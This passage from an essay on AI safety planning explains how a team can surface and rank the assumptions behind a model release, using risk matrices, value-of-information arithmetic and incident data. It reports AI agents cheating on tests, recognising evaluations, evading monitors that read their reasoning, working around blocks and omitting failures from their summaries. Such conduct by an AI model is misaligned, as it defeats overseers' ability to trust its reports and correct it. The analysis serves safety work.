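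OpenAI measured this and published it, so the second half of A4 is no longer an unstated assumption for OpenAI. It may still be one for a company that builds a product on the model. Such a company might read that the new model is similar on most tests, give that as its reason for upgrading, and never ask whether its own safeguards depend on the behaviour that differs. In the invented release, the company's safeguards would depend on that behaviour. Customers can't report a failure within a day if the assistant's summary leaves it out, so this fault would also make A5 less likely to hold.

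The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi takes this to mean that there was a decline despite similar scores on the other tests. That is possible, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it, while comparing them with a sample of real jobs could be.

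### Cheating rates across models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, published figures in late 2026 on how often agents cheat, for example by passing a check without doing the task. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 per cent of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the highest rates, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

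The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so A3 may be tolerable when a company moves from one of its own models to the next, but very risky when it switches supplier. The company's stated reason for switching would probably be that the new model does the job as well for less money. But a model that cheats may appear to do the job very well, so how far the company can trust that reason depends partly on its unstated assumption that the new model cheats no more than the old one.

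Even the low figures may be too high for some uses. If 1,000 customers each gave an agent 50 chances to cheat in a day, a rate of 0.8 per cent would mean 400 instances of cheating. Gray Swan says developers should aim for a rate very close to zero.

These rates come from tests, and the model with the lowest rate showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, so it could cheat more often in ordinary use. A team would need cheating rates for the same models in ordinary use to turn a ranking like this into a forecast, and nobody has published them.

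### What incident reports select for

Published incidents can help a safety team add to its list of assumptions, but they are a poor source of probabilities. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) explains that OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. These criteria are well suited to finding unstated assumptions, but they leave out repeated failures and assumptions that held. When a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, the company chose not to disclose the incident because it resembled others it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Counting published reports will therefore underestimate the failures that happen most often.

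Reports also come from settings that someone is monitoring. The six incidents that OpenAI published in September all came to light during training or evaluation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Models may misbehave more in those settings, or OpenAI may just watch them more closely there than on customers' computers.

An incident also has to leave traces to be recorded. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* rates each case by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and what it did to hide this. In 25 cases the agent did some of both. It did not effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs in any of them, so the catalogue concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. This is true of the listed cases, but a case in which the agent erased the evidence would be much less likely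 to be listed.

Finally, the company has to decide to publish. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover incidents like these. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep detailed records and give them to investigators on request. This would help outsiders explain an incident, but it would not help them count incidents that nobody noticed.

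To estimate how often an assumption fails, a team needs to know how many jobs went well. The 19 published incidents come from an unknown number of runs, so the team can't calculate a failure rate from them. A random sample of 1,000 jobs would let the team estimate that rate.

### Forecasts by the staff themselves

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 came from the simulation. Williams and colleagues do not report what OpenAI's safety staff expected, so their study can't show whether the staff would have forecast more accurately than the simulation, or even than the previous model's rates. In its account of GPT-4o, OpenAI says it expected a fairly subtle update, but it wrote this afterwards and gave no probability. The accounts of agent incidents also don't include predictions that staff recorded beforehand.

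A developer that already runs a simulation could fill this gap with little extra work, because it has defined the faults and will count them after release anyway. Before the simulation starts, each team member would record the rate they expect for each of the 20 faults. The developer would later score these forecasts alongside the simulation's forecasts and forecasts that assume no change.

The team could also make a second set of forecasts after seeing the simulation's results. An engineer who knew that the simulated browser differed from the real one might have rejected the simulation's forecast that calculator hacking would fall to 1.7 in 100,000. The company should let people in her position adjust the simulation's forecasts only if their adjustments usually make the forecasts more accurate.

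## Choosing which assumption to test first

A team that uses these methods may have dozens of assumptions but only have time to test two or three before a release. Planners and risk analysts have developed several ways to choose, and these can give opposite answers. For example, an assumption that is almost certainly false would be tested first under some of them and last under another.

To compare them, suppose the team behind the invented release has time to test only one of three assumptions. It has read OpenAI's accounts of agents that worked around restrictions, and its own assistant did something similar in early trials, so it considers A4 ("When something blocks its way, it stops and says so") 90 per cent likely to be false. It puts the chance of being false at 30 per cent for A2 (the model behaves in use as it did in the tests) and 5 per cent for A3 (the model has the last model's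 faults at similar rates).

If one of these assumptions is false and the team has done nothing about it, the company loses 100 units, which could be thousands of dollars or days of staff time. For each assumption, the team can spend 20 units on a fix that prevents the loss. It could start with a few hundred customers (A2), keep the old model for the riskiest jobs (A3), or write software that lists every blocked step for the customer (A4).

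### Importance and certainty

In Mason and Mitroff's procedure, opposing groups debate their assumptions. Each group charts its assumptions by how important they are to its plan and how certain it is of them. Mitroff, Emshoff and Kilmann (1979) published an early version of the method for company planners. According to the Institute for Manufacturing's *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing*, a group that wants a more precise ranking can compare its assumptions two at a time and calculate weights from the answers. The group then treats the important and certain assumptions as the "bedrock" of its plan, considers research on the important but uncertain ones, and may drop the rest.

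Accounts of the method differ about what "certain" means. The Institute for Manufacturing uses it to mean certain to be true. By that definition, A4 is the least certain of the three assumptions, and the team should investigate it first.

*Assumptional Analysis*, a later account by Kilmann, one of the method's developers, counts an assumption as certain if people are sure it is true or sure it is false. The least certain assumptions are those with a 50 per cent chance of being true. By this definition the team is 90 per cent certain about A4, 95 per cent about A3 and only 70 per cent about A2, so A2 most needs investigating. Kilmann would have the team rewrite A4 to say what it now believes, that the assistant often doesn't stop, and then reconsider its plan. He finds that groups who write down an assumption are sometimes astonished to see that they have relied for years on something plainly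 false.

Kilmann's definition is better for choosing tests, because a team learns little by testing something it is nearly sure about. But the chart leaves out what the team could do about a false assumption and how much that would cost. It also relies on people being honest about their doubts. Kilmann observes that people who argue strongly for a conclusion don't want to expose its weakest point, so a team keen to release its assistant may well rate A2 as more certain than it is.

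### Load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions

RAND's method classifies each assumption by whether it is load-bearing and whether it is vulnerable. A2, A3 and A4 are each load-bearing and vulnerable, so the method doesn't put them in order. It is better for shortening a long list. Dewar and colleagues consider 2,000 important assumptions clearly too many, and suggest keeping only those whose failure would force a larger change in the plan, though they would rather do this after removing the assumptions that aren't vulnerable. In a later book, Dewar adds a step for ranking the remaining assumptions, arranging them by importance and uncertainty much as Mason and Mitroff do.

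Office politics can also affect which assumptions count as important. Dewar and colleagues recall that in the 1920s the US Army's bureaucracy clamped down on the study of tank warfare, and that only the political skill of some officers kept it going. They recommend listing the important assumptions before anyone considers what the organisation would like to hear. If a manager then removes one, everybody can see who removed it. A safety team could keep the full list beside the shortened one for the same reason.

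### Multiplied risk scores

Many organisations score each risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, then multiply the two scores. They often display the results on a grid called a risk matrix, with low-priority cells in green and high-priority cells in red. Suppose each likelihood score covers a fifth of the range from 0 to 100 per cent, and a loss of 100 units scores 5 for severity. A4 then scores 25, A2 scores 10 and A3 scores 5.

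The score is a rough version of the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. The expected losses are 90 for A4, 30 for A2 and 5 for A3, so the order is the same. But Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved that rough scores must sometimes put risks in the wrong order. For example, suppose each severity score covers 20 units:

- A 39 per cent chance of losing 79 units has an expected loss of about 31. It scores 2 × 4 = 8.
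- A 41 per cent chance of losing 61 units has an expected loss of about 25. It scores 3 × 4 = 12.

The smaller risk gets the higher score, and moving the boundaries between scores doesn't help. These two risks are in neighbouring cells, on either side of the line at 40 per cent, and the expected loss increases along that line as the possible loss grows. So a risk near the high end of the line on one side will be greater than a risk near the low end on the other, wherever the line is. If a red cell touches a green one, some green risks must be greater than some red ones.

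A designer can avoid this by putting yellow cells between the red and the green. But a consistent matrix can't have a red cell in the row for the least likely events, because every cell in that row includes risks with almost no chance of happening. This is a problem for AI safety because a failure with a 15 per cent chance of causing the worst possible loss belongs in that row, so it can't get top priority.

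Cox calculated that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Matrices do worst when likelier risks are less severe. Suppose a team divides likelihood into two bands at 50 per cent and loss into two bands at 50 units, and that the percentage and the loss add up to 75 for every risk on its list. A 40 per cent chance of losing 35 units falls in the lower band on both scales, so the team rates it low. A 60 per cent chance of losing 15 units falls in the upper band for likelihood, so the team rates it medium. But the expected losses are 14 and 9 units. Every "medium" risk on this list has a smaller expected loss than every "low" one, so the team would do better choosing between them at random.

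Lists like this are quite common, according to the blog Eight to Late (2009). An AI company's list is probably similar, because the company will already have fixed any fault that was both frequent and severe. But the practical damage may be smaller than the theory suggests. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu built a matrix for the risks of infection from blood transfusions, where more frequent harms are less severe. They confirmed the problem but found that it had a limited effect on their data.

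The one good defence of scoring is that simple scoring models can outperform intuition if somebody checks their predictions against reality, as Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) points out. A safety team could do this by scoring the assumptions behind its last three releases, without looking at the outcomes, and then seeing whether the assumptions that failed had the highest scores. Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions, so most organisations that use them have probably never checked.

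### The value of a test

Charts and scores rank assumptions by how worrying they are. Value of information, which decision analysts developed in the 1960s, instead measures how much running a test first would improve the team's decision, on average.

Let *p* be the chance that an assumption is false, *L* the loss if it is, and *C* the cost of a fix that removes the loss. Without a test, the team can release the assistant as it is and expect to lose *pL*, or pay *C* for the fix. It will choose whichever is cheaper, so the release costs it min(*pL*, *C*). With a perfect test, it pays for the fix only if the assumption turns out to be false, which costs *pC* on average. The value of the test is the difference:

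min(*pL*, *C*) − *pC*

For A2, this is min(30, 20) − 6 = 14. The table gives the results for all three assumptions. Its last column is for a less reliable test.

| Assumption | Chance it is false | Risk score | Expected loss | Value of a perfect test | Value of an imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4: it stops when blocked and says so | 90% | 25 | 90 | 2 | 0 |
| A2: it behaves as it did in the tests | 30% | 10 | 30 | 14 | 7.8 |
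| A3: its faults are those of the last model | 5% | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1.3 |

A4 has by far the greatest expected loss, but testing it is worth the least. The team is so sure that A4 is false that it should make the fix immediately. A test could only save the team 20 units, in the one case in ten where the fix is unnecessary. The team should use value of information to choose what to test first, though expected loss is a reasonable guide to what to fix first.

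With these costs, a test would be worth most if the assumption had a 20 per cent chance of being false. The fix would then cost as much as the expected loss from leaving the assumption alone, so the team would have no reason to prefer either option, and a perfect test would be worth 16 units. At 50 per cent, where uncertainty is greatest on Kilmann's chart, the test would be worth only 10. If the team lowered its estimate of the chance that A4 is false to 20 per cent, A4 would move from last place to first.

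The formula also implies that a test is never worth more than the fix costs, because the team can always make the fix without testing. If engineers can make the assistant list its blocked steps in an afternoon, they shouldn't spend a week finding out whether they need to. If no fix costs less than the loss itself, the test is worth nothing, because the team would do the same thing whatever the result. Such an assumption also fails RAND's negation test.

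All this assumes that the team will act on the result. In 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, caused one of the worst industrial accidents in history. Leveson recounts that an audit two years earlier had found that alarms, the flare tower and the gas scrubber didn't work or were inadequate, but that the company didn't make sure anyone fixed them. Even an accurate audit has no value in this sense if it changes nothing. A team should write down which result would make it delay the release before it runs a test.

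The formula also assumes that the fix works. For example, the team may not know whether customers will read a list of blocked steps. If there is a 30 per cent chance that they won't, the fix for A4 depends on an assumption about as doubtful as A2, and testing the fix may be the best use of the team's time.

### Imperfect tests

Suppose the test detects 80 per cent of failures and also gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when the assumption is true. If the team tests A2 and pays for the fix only after an alarm, it has three costs:

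- It pays for a fix it needs: 0.3 × 0.8 × 20 = 4.8.
- It suffers a loss that the test missed: 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6.
- It pays for a fix after a false alarm: 0.7 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.4.

These add up to 12.2 units. Without the test, the team would spend 20 units on the fix, so the test is worth 7.8 units. The same calculation gives 1.3 units for A3.

Testing A4 has no value because the team would make the fix whatever the result. Even after a good result, there would still be a two in three chance that A4 was false, and an expected loss of about 67 units.

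Imperfect tests are even less useful when the possible loss is very large. If a failure of A3 caused a loss of 10,000 units instead of 100, the expected loss would be 500 units, far more than the 20 needed for the fix. A good test result would reduce the chance that A3 is false from 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent, but the expected loss would still be about 116 units, so the team should make the fix whatever the test shows. A good result would justify skipping the fix only if the test caught at least about 97 per cent of failures. After a good test result, a team that faces a possible catastrophe should therefore be slow to give up a precaution that takes few resources, particularly if the model may have recognised the test.

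The team should subtract the cost of each test from its value. If each test costs 5 units, only A2 is worth testing. Deployment simulation, in which a new model answers customers' past requests, might cost more, but one run provides evidence about several assumptions.

### When the team's probability is wrong

The value of information depends on the team's own probabilities, and people tend to be overconfident. Suppose a well-calibrated team would give A2 a 30 per cent chance of being false, but good test scores have led this team to say 5 per cent. It will value a perfect test of A2 at 4 units instead of 14. If the test costs 5 units, the team won't run it.

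The mistake does more harm than the ten-unit difference suggests. A team that says 5 per cent won't apply the fix either, so it will release the assistant with a true expected loss of 30. A perfect test would have reduced that to 6, a gain of 24 units, which is more than a well-calibrated team would have gained. Teams that think a test isn't worth running may therefore be the ones that would gain most from it.

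To guard against this, a team can calculate the value of the test for a range of probabilities. For A2, a perfect test is worth at least 4 units at any probability from 5 to 80 per cent. If one engineer says 5 per cent and another says 60, they can agree on a test that costs 3 units without settling their disagreement. They still have to agree roughly on the cost of the fix and the size of the loss, and for many AI failures nobody knows the size of the loss to within a factor of ten.

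Nobody seems to have compared these four ranking methods in a trial with an AI safety team. The calculation shows which test a team should choose if its numbers are right, but we don't know whether people who rank assumptions this way run better tests.

### Plausibility or probability

Leveson thinks safety engineers should avoid estimating these probabilities. She lists Chernobyl, Fukushima and the space shuttle *Challenger* among the accidents in systems where someone had estimated the probability of an accident at one in a billion or less. Engineers assumed the Boeing 787's batteries would fail once in ten million flight hours, but two failures occurred in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the assumed rate. After an accident, investigators often find that people had identified the hazard but done nothing about it because they considered it too unlikely.

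She attributes these errors partly to what the calculations leave out, such as operators' mistakes and flawed software, and partly to the way people think. When an event has no history, people try to imagine how it could happen, and if nothing comes to mind, they conclude it is very unlikely. They also tend to stop looking once they find one possible cause, and to underestimate causes that build up slowly.

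Leveson would ask only whether and how an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. If it could, somebody should keep checking it. This need not lead to expensive precautions, since rechecking an assumption from time to time takes little effort. But the team can't dismiss the hazard at the start of a project and forget about it. Dewar opens his book with a case in which this rule would have helped. A group of American officers is looking ahead in 1940, and one suggests that Japan might attack a naval base in Hawaii from the air. The others reject the idea without considering it.

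People who prefer probabilities can reply that "plausible" is just a vague way of saying "likely enough". Leveson admits this is a reasonable argument, but answers that people make fewer mistakes when they choose between "possible" and "impossible" than when they produce a number like 0.00000035 or choose between undefined labels like "remote" and "improbable".

But her own example shows that she can't avoid probability entirely. She says that engineers may ignore the chance of a meteorite hitting an aircraft, which is physically possible but has never happened. To ignore it, they must decide that its probability is too small to matter. The bigger problem for a safety team is that nearly every assumption about a new AI model could plausibly fail. If forty of them could fail and the team has time to test three, choosing which three will involve judging which are more likely to be false.

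The disagreement is smaller in practice, because the two sides are mostly talking about different decisions. Leveson wants to know what to monitor once a system is in use. Monitoring often takes little effort, so a team can watch every assumption that might plausibly fail. Tests before a release take up scarce time, and even a rough probability is better than none for choosing among them. The team can still use her point about imagination by asking engineers how an assumption could fail before asking how likely that is. An engineer who has to write down two ways the new model could have acquired a new fault may no longer give A3 only a 5 per cent chance of being false.

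### A ranking by 272 experts

Even a large and careful ranking can end in a near tie. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study published in June 2026, experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. For each one they divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was in the following five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. These are the five risks with the highest average severity if companies and governments take no new precautions:

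| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The first and fifth risks differ by 0.05 on a five-point scale. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so a different group of 34 to 163 people rated each one. Such a small difference could easily come from who happened to answer.

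The ranking also depends on the question asked. Overreliance on AI came eighth when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but only twentieth by severity. When they assumed that companies and governments would take pragmatic precautions, their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from competition between developers fell from about 17 per cent to 7 per cent, below environmental harm at 12 per cent. The severity scale also has the weakness that Cox found in risk matrices, because it gives a 5 both to a disaster that kills a million people and to one that kills everybody.

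The study had three rounds, from September to November 2025. The published report gives no figures for how much the ratings changed between rounds, so readers can't tell whether the experts persuaded each other. The data are public, so somebody could calculate the changes. But 58 of the 272 experts did not finish all three rounds, and the survey filled in each person's earlier answers automatically. If the ratings hardly changed, the experts might have had firm opinions, or they might just have found it easier to leave their old answers in place.

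The experts did not estimate what it would cost to reduce each risk or how well particular measures would work. They estimated the formula's *p* and *L* but not *C*, so nobody can use this ranking to decide what to test. Only nine of them said they worked for a frontier AI company. The study is therefore better evidence of what worries AI specialists than of how a safety team would rank its assumptions about one model.

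### Assumptions that share a cause

All four methods treat each assumption separately, which can waste tests. Suppose the team gives A1 ("Requests will resemble those that customers sent to the previous model") the same 30 per cent chance of being false as A2, and the loss and the cost of a separate fix are also the same. A perfect test of either is worth 14 units, so a team with time for two tests would choose A1 and A2.

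But the team built its tests from last year's requests. If customers now ask for different things, A1 is false, and A2 may well be false for the same reason. In the extreme case, the two assumptions are always both true or both false. Testing either one then settles both and is worth 28 units, and testing the other adds nothing. The team should use its second test on A3, even though A3 is further down the list.

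Cox (2009) argues in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* that when the benefits of different safety measures are correlated, an organisation that works down a list of priorities will usually get less for its money than one that chooses a set of measures together, as an investor chooses a portfolio. He notes that scoring systems in fields such as counter-terrorism and computer security ignore these correlations.

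A shared cause of failure is most dangerous when a team believes it has a backup. The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had several ways to stop a blowout, but according to Leveson, the same fault could disable all of them. *Challenger* had a second O-ring as a backup to the first. Engineers had shown years earlier that the second could not be relied on independently of the first, but nobody recorded this in the database at the centre where managers decided to launch. In the invented release, customers' reports and an automatic monitor might both depend on the assistant's own summary of its work. If so, both safeguards will fail at once when the summary leaves something out.

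A team can find some shared causes by checking whether its probabilities are consistent. For example, it might give A4 a 90 per cent chance of being false and A3 only 5 per cent. If the last model always stopped at obstacles, a failure to stop in the new one is a new fault, so A3 is false whenever A4 is. The chance that A3 is false is then at least 90 per cent, and a perfect test of A3 is worth no more than 2 units. The team's figures are consistent only if the last model often failed to stop too.

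### Assumptions that nobody has listed

A ranking can't include an assumption that nobody has thought of. In early 2026, no ranking method would have led Anthropic to test whether its classifiers were running on the platforms its contractors used unless somebody had first listed that question. Two competent teams can also produce quite different lists, as the studies of hazard analysis found.

Kilmann describes a nine-hour workshop that revealed such a gap among twenty specialists in organisational change. He grouped them into experts in personnel, in company structure and in relations between staff. Their lists of the people who mattered were about 95 per cent the same, but when they compared their assumptions, they realised that each group had assumed the other two kinds of expert had already done their work. Kilmann admits that he has no scientific evidence that the workshop changed how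 they thought. Still, a safety team could easily have the same gap. Those who write tests may assume that the monitors will catch whatever the tests miss, while those who run the monitors assume that the tests have already removed the worst faults.

Dewar and colleagues accept that planners can never know whether their list of assumptions is complete. They think missing an assumption matters much less than neglecting the most important ones already on the list, since the organisation adds to the list each time it repeats the exercise. This is reasonable for an army planning 15 years ahead, but less reassuring for a company that gives a new assistant to all its customers in one day. Such a company can at least repeat the exercise every few months.

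A team can roughly estimate the value of looking for more assumptions. In the earlier example, two teams found 16 assumptions between them, and the overlap suggested that about four more were missing. Suppose each missing assumption resembles A3, with a 5 per cent chance of being false, a loss of 100 units if it is, and a fix that takes 20 units. A search that revealed every failure would be worth 4 units per assumption, or 16 in total. A search that revealed half of the failures would be worth 8 units, slightly more than the imperfect test of A2.

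These numbers are invented too, and the true number of missing assumptions could be much higher. But they give a team some reason not to spend all its time on the assumptions at the top of its list. It could set aside a day to read a random sample of the assistant's jobs without looking for anything in particular, or to ask the people who run the assistant's servers what would surprise the safety team.
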